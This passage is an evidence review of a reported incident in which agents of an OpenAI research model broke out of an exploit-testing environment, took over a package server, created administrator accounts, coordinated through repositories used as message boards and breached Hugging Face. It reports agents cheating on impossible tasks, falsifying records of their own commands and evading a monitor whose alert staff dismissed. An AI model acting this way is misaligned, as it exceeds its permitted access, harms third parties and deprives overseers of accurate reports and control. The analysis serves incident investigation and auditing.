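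An experiment could settle much of this. In a properly sealed environment, researchers could give the research model the same tasks and tell some of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted their flags and stopped while the others kept searching, fear of the scorer probably drove the search. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it, so the company would have to make it available again.

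### Whether OpenAI contained the incident

Outsiders have to rely almost entirely on testimony about how the tests were shut down. OpenAI says its staff began stopping them on 19 July. Early the next day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but they later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI also says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident. This is some reassurance, but readers still depend on OpenAI's account of what CrowdStrike confirmed.

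The version found on 29 July shows that OpenAI's first list was incomplete. OpenAI's earlier failure to keep agents off the internet is more worrying. On 5 July, it discovered that agents had taken over the same package server, so it rebuilt the server and blocked the methods they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

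If OpenAI finds no further activity, the agents may have stopped, or they may be using a route OpenAI hasn't discovered. Records of computing use and outgoing network traffic would help distinguish these possibilities, provided OpenAI kept them on systems the agents couldn't alter.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is an inference about an alert that never happened, and an alert doesn't stop an attack unless somebody acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

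OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule addresses the June failure more directly than a better monitor does. An auditor could test both by staging an incident without warning the staff, and by checking how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it raises many, staff may start to dismiss real alerts.

### Two reports from one set of records

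The two reports largely agree on the sequence of events, sometimes almost to the minute. Wijk and colleagues say that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at around 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI gives 9:41. But both reports relied on OpenAI's records, so a gap or an error in those records could have made both wrong. OpenAI also used the investigators' findings in its own report and commented on their drafts. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the same investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, so that summary adds no corroboration.

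The investigators' judgement was more independent than their data. They demanded better transcripts when the first ones proved inadequate, and they published a view of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

The reports also differ on some figures. OpenAI says the agent found 14 valid credentials on 10 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two. The agent's message to the board should show which figure is right, or whether the agent posted two credentials first and the others later.

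Impossible tasks led many agents to cheat, and the accounts also differ on how many there were. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI says that no model has produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). If the creators are right, models must have obtained correct flags for some impossible tasks in an unintended way. OpenAI's scoring could have missed this because it didn't check how an agent got its flag. The transcripts of successful attempts at the disputed tasks would show whether this happened.

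Hugging Face's records are a separate source. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and at first didn't know which model was behind them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

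A fault in OpenAI's logs couldn't have put those traces in Hugging Face's records, so the match is strong corroboration that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. The details of the match come from OpenAI, but the company had little reason to invent evidence against itself. Hugging Face's records can't confirm what the agents wrote on the message board or why they attacked.

### How far the findings extend

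The incident shows that AI agents can organise a large attack that nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence of how often other agents would do so. OpenAI had trained the research model, which it never intended to release, to be persistent and to work with other agents. The copies of Sol were running without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Many agents had impossible tasks and could work on them for days. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

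OpenAI also ran experiments with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. It says the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and the outside investigators didn't check them. The result is encouraging for Codex users, but customers who run the models with other software may not get the same protection.

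Some evidence suggests that the behaviour wasn't limited to one model. OpenAI says that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier ones to regain administrator access to the package server. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Calculating how often agents behave this way would also require knowing how many similar agents behaved properly.

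Knowing the cause would help predict where the behaviour might recur. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting systems it wasn't meant to use, and that it did this more often as training went on. The outside investigators could not test this explanation because their remit did not cover training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine such causes after serious incidents, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

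The most useful finding for the file assistant's audit is that agents falsified records of their own commands. An agent with enough control over a computer may be able to falsify the log an auditor reads, so the assistant's auditor should ask the developer to record file deletions on a machine the assistant cannot reach.
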